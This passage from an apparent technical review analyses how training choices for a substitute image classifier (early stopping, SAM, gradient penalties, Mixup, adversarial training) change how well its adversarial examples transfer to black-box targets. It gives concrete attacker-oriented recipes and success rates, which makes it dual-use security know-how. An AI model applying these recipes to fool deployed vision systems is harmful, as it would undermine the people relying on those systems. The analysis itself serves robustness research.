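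"Early stopping" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because a substitute whose learning rate drops at epoch 125 of 150 produces its most transferable examples after more than five-sixths of its training. Training for many epochs at the lower rate reduces transferability, and the total number of epochs matters much less. An attacker who followed the advice to "stop at epoch 54" but used a different schedule could easily miss the peak. These experiments do not show where the peak would fall if the learning rate declined smoothly over the whole run, as it does in many modern schedules.

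### Do networks learn robust features first?

The first widely accepted explanation relied on the distinction between robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each image. In a problem with two classes, labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *f*(*x*) tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of *y f*(*x*) is positive. It is γ-robust if the average stays at or above γ even when an attacker picks the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ:

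$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature has a positive average on clean images but fails this condition for every γ ≥ 0.

Three papers from 2021 argued that networks learn mainly robust features at first and non-robust ones later. They are *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* by Benz, Zhang and Kweon, *Early Stop And Adversarial Training Yield Better surrogate Model* by Chaoning Zhang, Cho and colleagues, and Nitin's *SGD on Neural Networks learns Robust Features before Non-Robust*. As Gubri and colleagues summarize the argument, robust features are less brittle, so attacking them produces perturbations that work on more networks. Attackers can still exploit these features because a feature that is robust to one perturbation budget or norm may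 not be robust to a larger budget or another norm. Continued training adds brittle features, and the substitute's adversarial examples then depend on details that other networks may not share.

This hypothesis can be tested with two substitutes, one that can learn only robust features and one that can learn only non-robust features, which supposedly develop late. The first substitute's examples should transfer best early in training, while the second's should keep transferring better as training continues. The two transfer rates would cross when plotted against the number of epochs.

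Gubri and colleagues tested the prediction with altered versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues. For the robust version, Ilyas and colleagues took a random starting image for each training image and changed it until an adversarially trained network represented the two the same way. The new image contains the features that network uses, but few others. They made a non-robust version the same way, but with an ordinarily trained network.

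Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 substitutes on the two versions of the training images, with three seeds each, and attacked ten ordinary targets. The transfer curves for the two kinds of substitute did not cross. For every target, both curves peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined, as did the curve for a substitute trained on the original images.

They then reversed the experiment, training the substitute on ordinary CIFAR-10 and the targets on four altered datasets: the robust and non-robust versions, and two made of adversarial images with wrong labels. Tsilivis and Kempe explain in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* that a classifier trained on such images can still do well on normal test images. Since the labels are wrong for the visible content, the classifier must be learning from the non-robust features that the perturbations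 added. The same early epoch was best against all four targets, even those that had only non-robust features to rely on, where the hypothesis predicts that a late checkpoint should be better.

These results are strong evidence against a simple switch from robust to non-robust features, but weaker evidence against an explanation in which brittleness is a matter of degree. Chaoning Zhang, Cho and colleagues blame "very non-robust features" in their paper's subtitle, and a network could learn moderately brittle features before extremely brittle ones. A substitute trained only on non-robust features would then also get worse late in training. The altered datasets cannot rule this out because they sort features into only two groups, and they separate even those imperfectly.

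The learning-rate experiments are a problem for both versions of the hypothesis. If brittle features simply took longer to learn, a network that trained at a constant rate for 150 epochs should have learned them too, and its transfer rate should have fallen. Networks may be unable to learn the most brittle features until the learning rate drops, but a defender of the hypothesis would then need to explain how the learning rate controls which features a network learns.

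### Sharpness as an alternative explanation

Gubri and colleagues propose that transfer declines because the substitute settles into sharp regions of the loss, where its internal representation becomes too specific to that network. They measured sharpness on CIFAR-10 at every epoch using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and its trace is the total over all directions. Both fell abruptly after each drop in the learning rate, just as transfer peaked. As training continued, the loss kept falling, but sharpness slowly increased and transfer declined.

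A simplified example shows how the learning rate could produce this sequence. Suppose that a single weight is at a distance *w* from the bottom of a valley, where the loss is ½*hw*² and *h* is the curvature. The gradient is *hw*, so one update with learning rate η changes the distance to

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta h)\,w$$

If η*h* is between 1 and 2, each update overshoots the bottom of the valley but ends closer to it. If η*h* is above 2, each update moves the weight farther away. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight therefore overshoots where the curvature is above 10 and cannot settle where it is above 20. Dropping the rate to 0.01 raises these thresholds to 100 and 200. The weight can then descend into valleys it was jumping across, which lowers the loss quickly. It can also settle in much narrower valleys than before. Real training adds momentum and random batches of images, so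 the exact thresholds differ, but the example fits the finding that a constant high rate produced neither the peak nor the decline.

Gubri and colleagues tested part of this account by estimating, at every fourth update, whether the step had overshot the lowest point along its direction. Overshooting was more common in the five epochs before each drop than in the epochs just after (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the first drop and p = 0.004 for the second). Successive updates in one run are not independent, so these p-values overstate the evidence, especially the first.

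The sharpness explanation also has gaps. A drop in the learning rate changes the loss, accuracy and sharpness at once, so the timing of these changes alone cannot show that sharpness affects transfer. More direct evidence is that adversarial examples transferred better from substitutes trained with SAM, which deliberately reduces sharpness, than from early-stopped ones. Sharpness also describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, whereas an attacker changes the image, and a complete explanation has to connect the two.

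Sharpness also does not yet explain the ImageNet results. The learning rate drops there too, but early stopping gained only about 2 points and did not improve transfer to transformers. Because Gubri and colleagues tracked sharpness during training only on CIFAR-10, we cannot tell from their data whether the ImageNet substitute became less sharp than the CIFAR-10 one or whether sharpness mattered less for its transfer. Measuring sharpness at each ImageNet epoch, and for a MobileNetV2 substitute, would be a good test.

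### Combining checkpoints from one run

An attacker can use many saved checkpoints at once instead of choosing one. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training* (2025), Li, He and colleagues attacked dozens of checkpoints from a single training run together. At each step, their attack averages the gradients from all the selected checkpoints and moves the image according to the sign of the average.

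Their selection rule avoids checkpoints that have overfitted the training data. For each checkpoint *t*, they compute the gap *G*ₜ between training accuracy and validation accuracy, and convert it to an importance score:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{-kG_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-kG_j}}$$

*N* is the number of checkpoints and *k* is a scaling factor, which they set to 1. They discard checkpoints whose validation accuracy is below 60% of its final value, because a barely trained network can have a small gap even if it hasn't learned the task. They take the remaining checkpoints in order of importance until the scores add up to 98%. The scores affect only the selection, since every selected checkpoint has equal weight in the attack.

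Reproducing the rule with *k* = 1 requires measuring the gap in percentage points rather than as a fraction. Li and colleagues found that the top 40 of about 100 checkpoints held nearly all of the total importance. If gaps were fractions between 0 and 1, no score could be more than *e* ≈ 2.7 times another, so the top 40 could hold at most about 64%. With percentage points, a checkpoint with a gap of 2 scores about 3,000 times as high as one with a gap of 10.

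The main ImageNet tests used iterated FGSM with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table compares the method with a conventional ensemble of four fully trained networks and with Large Geometric Vicinity (LGV), which collects variants of one trained network by training it further at a high learning rate. Each figure is the average success rate on four targets of one type.

| Attack | Substitute architectures | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
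|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional ensemble | ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-Tiny, DeiT-Tiny | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| LGV | ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| Checkpoints | ResNet-18 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Checkpoints | ViT-Tiny | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Checkpoints | ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny | 91.1% | 61.8% |

Checkpoints from one ResNet-18 run beat the four-architecture ensemble by almost 37 points on convolutional targets but did worse than it on transformers. Adding checkpoints from a small transformer raised the success rate on transformer targets from 33.3% to 61.8%, so a second type of architecture was still useful when checkpoints were combined.

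The selection experiments support the view that late checkpoints are worse substitutes. When Li and colleagues added the least important checkpoints, which had the largest accuracy gaps, the average success rate fell. Over all eight targets, their selection rule reached a success rate of 61.2%, compared with 54.3% for checkpoints drawn uniformly at random from the run. They did not compare it with taking the epochs after the first drop in the learning rate. The accuracy gap is usually smallest before that drop, so the rule probably selects many checkpoints from that period. Judging by the results of Gubri and colleagues, these would transfer less well individually than checkpoints from just after the drop.

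It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from combining checkpoints and how much from leaving out the late ones, because the comparisons do not include the best single early-stopped checkpoint. The CIFAR-10 results do not resolve this, because a single checkpoint might have done nearly as well. The method fooled four targets 99.9% of the time at 16/255, against 91.7% for the conventional ensemble, but a single early-stopped ResNet-50 had already fooled other CIFAR-10 targets 96% of the time at 8/255. Success rates this close to 100% also limit what can be learned from two other CIFAR-10 tests, in which the method reached 98.3% with the Adam optimizer and 98.4% with a substitute trained on only 5,000 images that the target had not seen.

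A fair test would also have to account for computation. With 40 checkpoints and ten steps, the attack computes 400 gradients per image, whereas the same attack on one checkpoint computes ten. Li and colleagues tried drawing four of the selected checkpoints at random for each step, which takes a tenth of the gradient computations. The success rate was then 82.1% on the convolutional ImageNet targets and 26.8% on the transformers, both about 7 points lower than with all 40 checkpoints.

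## What happens when the substitute is regularized

Early stopping ends training before transfer has declined far, while regularization affects training from the first epoch by adding a penalty to the loss, changing how the weights move, or altering the training images and labels. These methods can have opposite effects on transfer. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial examples from ordinary ResNet-18 substitutes fooled a ResNet-50 target on 79.9% of images. The rate was 97.5% for substitutes trained with SAM and 19.5% for those trained with strong CutMix. All three kinds of substitute had clean accuracies between 94% and 96%.

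In the formulas below, θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ is the ordinary loss on one image *x*, *L*(θ) is the average of ℓ over the training images, and λ sets the strength of a penalty.

### Weight decay

With weight decay, training minimizes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Gubri and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 substitutes with seven values of weight decay λ from 0.000005 to 0.005, using ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and averaged the transfer rate over ten targets. The two larger networks did best with 0.0005, the value used to train the targets. ResNet-18 did best with weaker decay, perhaps because a small network needs the extra freedom to imitate larger ones.

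A substitute may work best when its weight decay matches that of the targets, or 0.0005 may be a good setting for networks of this size. Every target in the sweep used 0.0005, so the results fit both explanations. Repeating the sweep against targets trained with 0.0001 would distinguish between them, because the substitute's best weight decay should change only if matching matters.

The peak in the sweep by Gubri and colleagues can be consistent with *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis et al., 2019), which found, as Zhang and colleagues summarize it, that more strongly regularized substitutes transfer better on average. For the larger networks in the sweep, the best of the seven weight decay values was the fifth, counting from the weakest. If transfer rises steadily up to that value and then falls, the stronger decay wins in at least 10 of the 21 possible pairs of values and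 loses in at least three. Someone who compared only weak and moderate values would conclude that stronger decay improves transfer.

Weight decay also limits a network's sensitivity to the image less directly than the other penalties do. ResNets contain batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer, so shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor barely changes the network's predictions. The outputs of a network with small weights can therefore still change a lot when the image changes slightly.

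### Sharpness-aware minimization

SAM minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert e\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + e)$$

The radius ρ affects which valley of the loss has the lower worst-case loss. As a simplified example, suppose that the loss for a single weight has two valleys, one with a curvature of 100 and one with a curvature of 10, and that the bottom of the sharper valley is lower by 0.2. Moving a distance ρ from the bottom of a valley raises the loss by half the curvature times ρ². With ρ = 0.05, the loss rises by 0.125 in the sharp valley and 0.0125 in the flat one, so the sharp valley still has the lower worst-case loss. With ρ = 0.3, the increases are 4.5 and 0.45, so the flat valley has a much lower worst-case loss.

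Gubri and colleagues chose a SAM radius of about 0.3 for transfer, which is at the top of the range that researchers tried when tuning for clean accuracy (up to 0.2 or 0.3). AGSAM is a variant of SAM that adapts the neighborhood to the size of each weight and changes the gradient used for the update. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), like SAM, tends to find flatter regions, and does so by averaging the weights from the last quarter of the epochs. The table gives Gubri and colleagues' average success rates over ten targets at 4/255, with ResNet-50 substitutes.

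| Substitute's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.1% | 17.8% | 1× |
| SWA | 60.3% | 20.8% | 1× |
| LookSAM, large radius | 77.5% | 34.9% | 1.2× |
| SAM, large radius | 85.5% | 48.8% | 2× |
| AGSAM, large radius | 85.7% | 53.1% | 2× |

SAM gained 29 points on CIFAR-10 and 31 on ImageNet, far more than early stopping did in the same experiments. The ImageNet gain is more notable because Gubri and colleagues reused the radius they had tuned on CIFAR-10. SAM also helped at other budgets, raising the ImageNet average from 7% to 25% at 2/255 and from 35% to 69% at 8/255.

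Much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from using SAM at all. In a separate comparison, SAM with the original radius of 0.05 reached 77.3%, against 56.6% for ordinary training. The larger radius added about 8 more points. The same calculation isn't possible for ImageNet, because the test of the original radius used a ResNet-18 substitute, for which SAM raised the rate from 13.3% to 18.7%.

The larger radius reduces clean accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 fell from 75.7% with ordinary training to 74.5% with the larger radius. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy from 94.5% to 95.3% with the original radius, but only to 94.6% with the larger one. The best radius for clean accuracy is therefore not the best for transfer.

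SAM helped less against transformers than against convolutional networks. At 4/255 on ImageNet, it raised the attack success rate from 44.5% to 85.7% on a separately trained ResNet-50 and from 16.2% to 58.2% on VGG-19. The odds of success rose about sevenfold on both. The success rate rose from 1.8% to 4.0% on ViT-B and from 3.3% to 8.2% on Swin-S, which multiplied the odds by 2.3 and 2.6. Because the odds also rose less for transformers, their low starting success rates cannot fully explain their smaller gains in percentage points.

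Zhang and colleagues independently confirmed SAM's benefit on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 substitute and a SAM radius of 0.1. With perturbations of up to 4/255, SAM raised the average over their four targets from 55% to 76%. They lowered the learning rate smoothly throughout training, whereas Gubri and colleagues cut it in two steps, so SAM's advantage does not depend on sudden cuts in the learning rate.

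The evidence is weaker for substitutes that are themselves vision transformers, because Zhang and colleagues compare SAM-trained transformers with standard ones that also had more pretraining data and stronger augmentation. With ViT-B/32, which cuts the image into larger patches than ViT-B/16, the SAM version also transferred better to all six targets, by 11 to 20 points at 16/255, despite its lower clean accuracy (73.7% versus 80.7%). But when the attack also used momentum and random resizing, this advantage fell below 1 point on two targets, whereas with ViT-B/16 it was still at least 14 points on every target. A controlled test would train one transformer architecture from scratch with and without SAM, using the same images and augmentation.

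### Penalties on gradients

Input gradient regularization and Jacobian regularization penalize the network's sensitivity to the image, while explicit gradient regularization penalizes the loss's sensitivity to the weights. The table shows what each method minimizes and the untargeted transfer rates that Zhang and colleagues report for PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The rates are averages over three seeds, with the published error bars. In the table, *f* is the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

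| Method | Training minimizes | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ℓ | 79.9 ± 3.4 | 71.4 ± 3.5 | 80.1 ± 3.2 | 93.0 ± 1.2 |
| Input gradient regularization | ℓ + λ‖∂ℓ/∂*x*‖ | 96.0 ± 0.4 | 93.2 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 0.6 | 96.9 ± 0.6 |
| Jacobian regularization | ℓ + λ‖∂*f*/∂*x*‖ | 94.1 ± 0.7 | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 93.4 ± 0.6 | 97.7 ± 0.5 |
| Explicit gradient regularization | *L* + ½λ‖∂*L*/∂θ‖² | 94.2 ± 1.4 | 87.1 ± 5.3 | 87.9 ± 4.7 | 92.8 ± 5.3 |
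| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | highest *L*(θ + *e*) with ‖*e*‖ ≤ ρ | 97.5 ± 0.5 | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 0.1 | 99.6 ± 0.1 |

SAM had the highest transfer rate on every target. Explicit gradient regularization also acts on the weights, but its results varied far more between seeds, and it brought no gain on DenseNet-121.

The methods' results differ more at 4/255. On DenseNet-121, ordinary training gave 70.7%, SAM 88.5% and Jacobian regularization 84.1%, but input gradient regularization gave only 63.7%. That penalty reduced transfer to this target at 4/255, although it had improved it at 8/255. The joint rate that Zhang and colleagues use may contribute to this, because penalizing input gradients makes the substitute harder to fool, especially at small budgets.

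The differences were larger for targeted attacks at 8/255. On the ResNet-50 target, attacks from the ordinarily trained substitute reached the chosen class on 39.4% of images, compared with 70.8% for input gradient regularization, 74.7% for SAM and 75.2% for Jacobian regularization. Across the three budgets and four targets, Jacobian regularization beat SAM in five of the 12 targeted tests but only one of the 12 untargeted ones.

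### Why the order may reverse on ImageNette

On ImageNette, with ResNet-50 substitutes, the penalties on input gradients overtook SAM. The table gives untargeted rates at 8/255.

| Method | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.7 ± 1.1 | 42.7 ± 3.5 | 18.3 ± 0.7 | 18.5 ± 1.3 |
| Input gradient regularization | 62.5 ± 14.3 | 85.6 ± 9.0 | 65.2 ± 16.4 | 58.4 ± 14.0 |
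| Jacobian regularization | 68.5 ± 2.1 | 87.0 ± 0.2 | 67.6 ± 3.6 | 56.0 ± 5.6 |
| Explicit gradient regularization | 33.3 ± 9.9 | 51.1 ± 8.7 | 20.7 ± 3.7 | 20.5 ± 3.3 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 58.7 ± 2.7 | 72.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.7 |

The reversal is much better established for Jacobian regularization than for input gradient regularization. If the error bars are standard deviations, the 95% interval for a mean over three seeds is about 2.5 times as wide as the bar. On MobileNetV2, the interval would then be 65 ± 41% for input gradient regularization, which includes SAM's 42.3%, and 68 ± 9% for Jacobian regularization, which excludes it. Results on the other three targets add little independent evidence because they come from the same three substitutes.

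Besides the differences in architecture and starting weights noted earlier, the results for the two datasets use different strengths of SAM relative to the values Zhang and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, they tried radii from 0.01 to 0.2, and the main table uses the middle one, 0.1. On ImageNette, they tried radii from 0.2 to 3, and the main table uses the smallest, 0.2. It also uses the weakest setting of explicit gradient regularization on ImageNette. SAM may have ranked lower there partly because the table uses a mild version of it. A larger radius helped Gubri and colleagues considerably, so the transfer rates at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 1 would better test whether the order really reverses.

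### Adding a penalty to a finished network

An attacker can also add a penalty to a network that someone else has already trained. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS*, fine-tuned networks for ten epochs with penalties on how fast the loss changes around each image. The method's name stands for "Lipschitz regularized surrogate", after the Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. One version penalizes the squared gradient of the loss, and another penalizes the second derivatives, which measure how fast that gradient changes:

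$$\ell + \lambda_1 \lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell + \lambda_2 \lVert \nabla_x^2 \ell \rVert_2^2$$

A third version uses both penalties. Computing all the second derivatives for an image would take too much memory and time, so Wu and colleagues estimate both penalties by comparing the image with a nearby point. For the first penalty, the estimate is

$$\left(\frac{\ell(x + h d) - \ell(x)}{h}\right)^2, \qquad d = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

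The point *x* + *hd* is an FGSM example with budget *h* = 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The penalty therefore depends on how much a small FGSM attack raises the loss, so the method is closely related to adversarial training. Because *d* contains only signs, the estimate approximates the square of the sum of the absolute gradient values, not the squared L2 length in the formula. The first quantity can be far larger than the second for an image with many pixels, which affects how to set λ.

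The table shows average success rates with PGD. The CIFAR-10 tests used a DenseNet substitute and five targets, and the ImageNet tests used a ResNet-50 substitute and ten targets. The ImageNet averages are recalculated from the rates on individual targets, because the printed averages for the fine-tuned substitutes are up to 0.9 points too high.

| Substitute | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 |
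|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 38.8% | 64.9% | 27.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 58.9% | 91.6% | 63.7% |
| Second-derivative penalty | 64.2% | 93.7% | 66.9% |
| Both penalties | 68.9% | 95.5% | 69.6% |

On ImageNet, plain PGD on the substitute with the gradient penalty did about as well as the strongest of six more elaborate attacks on the original network. That attack, ILA++ (a later version of the Intermediate Level Attack), averaged 62.9%. Using a more elaborate attack on a regularized substitute can also help. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, an attack that averages gradients over shifted copies of the image rose from 41.9% on the original substitute to 75.9% on the one with both penalties.

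The comparison does not fully isolate the penalty's effect, because the regularized networks trained for ten more epochs than the originals. Fine-tuning the original for ten epochs with the same learning rate and no penalty would provide the missing baseline. Wu and colleagues include λ = 0 when they vary the penalty's strength on CIFAR-10, but this is a control only if that network also trained for the extra epochs. The tables also don't show how much results vary between seeds. Neither problem is likely to account for most of the gains, which reach 30 to 40 points, but either could affect the ranking of the three versions, which are only a few points apart.

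The step size is worth checking when reproducing the second-derivative penalty. Wu and colleagues give *h* = 1.5 for ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If *d* is the sign of the gradient, as the formula states, this step moves every pixel value by more than its whole range. The code may divide *d* by its length first, which would make the step much smaller.

It is also unclear whether the penalty helps more during fine-tuning or when training from scratch. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with the gradient penalty gained 20 points, while Zhang and colleagues gained about 4 points on average by training from scratch with input gradient regularization. These gains are not comparable because the networks, targets, penalty strengths and definitions of success all differ. Applying the same penalty both ways to one architecture would show whether it is better to start from a network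 that has already learned the task.

### Limiting how much each layer can amplify

The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, ‖*W*‖₂, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Multiplying the norms of all the layers gives an upper limit on how much the network can amplify a change in the image, provided that the functions between the layers do not amplify it further:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le \left(\prod_{i} \lVert W_i \rVert_2\right) \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

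With ten layers, a norm of 2 in every layer allows amplification by a factor of 1,024, while a norm of 1.2 allows a factor of about 6. Spectral normalization enforces a cap β by rescaling any matrix whose norm exceeds it:

$$W \leftarrow W \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\beta}{\lVert W \rVert_2}\right)$$

Wang and Farnia, in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), give a theoretical argument for such caps. They consider a whole class of possible targets and score an attack by the loss of whichever target withstands it best. The attack's generalization error is the difference between this score on the *n* training images and its expected value on new images:

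$$\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}(\delta) = \min_{v} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_v(x_i + \delta_i), y_i\big) - \min_{v} \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_v(X + \delta), Y\big)\Big]$$

Here *f*ᵥ is one of the possible targets and δ is the perturbation for each image. Wang and Farnia prove an upper bound on this error, and the bound shrinks as the spectral norms of the substitute's layers shrink. In their experiments on several image datasets and architectures, both spectral regularization and early stopping made adversarial examples more transferable.

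The theorem explains less than the experiments suggest. It bounds the difference between an attack's performance on training images and on new ones, but not the performance itself. A substitute with weights close to zero would have a very small bound, but its gradients would be too weak to produce useful perturbations. The proof also covers an attack that penalizes large perturbations instead of forbidding them, and it requires the substitute's loss to be sufficiently smooth. Capping the spectral norms also makes the network less sensitive to its input, as the gradient penalties do, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this lower sensitivity is why capping helps transfer.

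Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also found that transfer rose as they tightened such a limit, but they applied it to the targets as well as the substitutes and reported a conditional rate. To isolate the substitute's effect, an experimenter would limit only the substitute's layers, use ordinary targets, and count the targets' errors over all the altered images.

### Augmentation and label smoothing

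Data augmentation leaves the loss function alone and changes the examples that go into it. Mixup, for instance, trains on

$$\tilde{x} = b\,x_i + (1-b)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = b\,y_i + (1-b)\,y_j$$

where *b* is a random number between 0 and 1. For label smoothing, *p* is the probability taken from the true class and shared among the others.

The table compares the weakest and strongest settings that Zhang and colleagues used. It gives untargeted PGD transfer rates at 8/255 on two targets for each dataset, and the clean accuracy of one CIFAR-10 substitute per setting. Error bars in the four transfer-rate columns are at most 4.5 points.

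| Substitute's training | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | ImageNette, VGG-16 | ImageNette, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 28.7% | 42.7% |
| Mixup, 10% of samples | 95.0% | 57.1% | 74.0% | 20.7% | 22.7% |
| Mixup, 90% of samples | 96.1% | 31.3% | 40.7% | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| CutMix, 10% of samples | 95.5% | 46.4% | 62.8% | 16.5% | 18.1% |
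| CutMix, 90% of samples | 95.9% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Cutout, smallest region | 95.1% | 78.7% | 92.3% | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| Cutout, largest region | 95.8% | 63.9% | 80.4% | 25.1% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, *p* = 0.1 | 94.8% | 47.5% | 61.8% | 13.2% | 14.7% |
| Label smoothing, *p* = 0.5 | 94.4% | 50.7% | 63.4% | 9.1% | 10.2% |

Even mild Mixup, applied to one sample in ten, reduced transfer to the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 target by 23 points. Mild CutMix reduced it by 33 points and mild label smoothing by 32. Mild Cutout made no clear difference. Cutout is the only one of the four that leaves the labels unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing labels alters the direction of the substitute's gradients more than hiding part of an image does.

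Stronger Mixup, CutMix and Cutout reduced transfer further on both datasets. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 in label smoothing also reduced transfer on ImageNette, but slightly increased it on CIFAR-10.

The size of the label-smoothing effect on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including one that does not use gradients. On the ResNet-50 target at 8/255, the rate was 62.9 ± 7.9% for ordinary training and 54.3 ± 9.4% with *p* = 0.1. This difference of about 9 points is within the variation between seeds, whereas the difference under PGD was 32 points. Much of the apparent harm on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from how PGD behaves on networks trained with smoothed labels. On ImageNette, label smoothing still lowered the rate considerably under AutoAttack, from 27.4% to 11.1% on VGG-16. Strong CutMix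 gave far lower rates than ordinary training under both attacks and on both datasets.

Many training recipes include Mixup, CutMix or label smoothing to improve accuracy. Two sets of downloaded weights for the same architecture can therefore differ greatly as substitutes, and the more accurate set may be the worse substitute.

### Clean accuracy is a poor guide

On CIFAR-10, the substitute trained with input gradient regularization had a clean accuracy of 92.8%, and its adversarial examples transferred to ResNet-50 at a rate of 96.0%. The substitute trained with strong Mixup had the highest accuracy, 96.1%, but a transfer rate of only 31.3%. SAM improved both accuracy and transfer, so higher accuracy does not always mean lower transfer.

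For each target and budget, Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between clean accuracy and transfer rate across their substitutes. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.29. For all eight targets, the correlation fell as the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. Most of the substitutes were above 90% accuracy, so these figures are weak evidence about networks that have barely learned the task.

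A small gap between training and test accuracy predicts transfer no better. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 5.6 points for ordinary training, 3.9 for strong Mixup and 7.2 for input gradient regularization, and the substitute with the largest gap transferred best. This conflicts with Wang and Farnia's broad claim that a substitute that generalizes better produces more transferable examples, but not with their theorem, which concerns the attack's performance on training and new images rather than the network's clean accuracy.

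An attacker who cannot query the target can still choose a good substitute by testing each candidate's adversarial examples on other networks, as Gubri and colleagues did when they tuned SAM's radius. Choosing by validation accuracy would instead have favored the original radius over the larger one, and strong Mixup over the gradient penalties.

### Combining methods

SAM acts on the weights and Jacobian regularization on the input, so Zhang and colleagues tried them together. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the combination fooled the ResNet-50 target on 83.1% of images, compared with 76.1% for SAM alone and 74.2% for Jacobian regularization alone. On ImageNette at 8/255, it fooled VGG-16 on 76.6% of images, compared with 58.7% for SAM and 68.5% for Jacobian regularization.

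SAM and input gradient regularization each help at a moderate budget, but combining them was less reliable. The combination beat SAM alone on all four ImageNette targets at 8/255 but did worse than SAM alone on every CIFAR-10 target at 4/255. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the rate fell from 76.1% to 64.7% on ResNet-50 and from 88.5% to 65.4% on DenseNet-121, below the 70.7% for ordinary training.

SAM also improves most attack algorithms. With a ResNet-50 substitute on ImageNet and perturbations of up to 4/255, Gubri and colleagues found that SAM raised the average success rate of the momentum attack from 26.8% to 59.6%. For an attack that randomly resizes the image, the rate rose from 47.0% to 72.5%. The exception was LGV, which attacks copies of a trained network saved during further training. Starting from a SAM network raised LGV's average rate only from 53.5% to 54.7% and lowered its rate on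 three of the ten targets.

Gubri and colleagues suspected that LGV conflicts with SAM because LGV's extra training used ordinary updates. The CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this. At 4/255, a single SAM network fooled the ResNet-50 target on 76.8% of images. Collecting copies with ordinary updates reduced this to 70.8%, even though the attack then used many networks. Collecting them with SAM gave 81.5%. An attacker who fine-tunes a SAM-trained substitute should therefore keep using SAM.

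## What happens when the substitute is adversarially trained

Adversarial training makes a substitute harder to fool, and its effect on transfer depends on the size of the perturbations used in training. Substitutes trained against very small perturbations produce adversarial examples that transfer better than those from ordinary substitutes. With larger training perturbations, this advantage shrinks and can become a disadvantage.

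### The rise and fall on ImageNet

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, measured this curve with targeted attacks. They used ten ResNet-50 networks that another group had trained on ImageNet, one ordinarily and nine adversarially with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. These budgets are small for images of 224 × 224 pixels. Spread evenly over the image, a budget of 0.1 changes each color value by about 0.07 on the 0–255 scale, and a budget of 1 changes it by about 0.7.

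The attack used 1,000 validation images, one from each class, and chose a random wrong class for each. It ran for 300 steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and combined momentum, random resizing and gradient blurring. Each step raised the substitute's logit for the chosen class. The table gives the share of images that each target classified as the chosen class. The last two targets are transformers, and one of them, CLIP, was trained to match images with captions instead of class labels.

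| Target | Ordinary substitute | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
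| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

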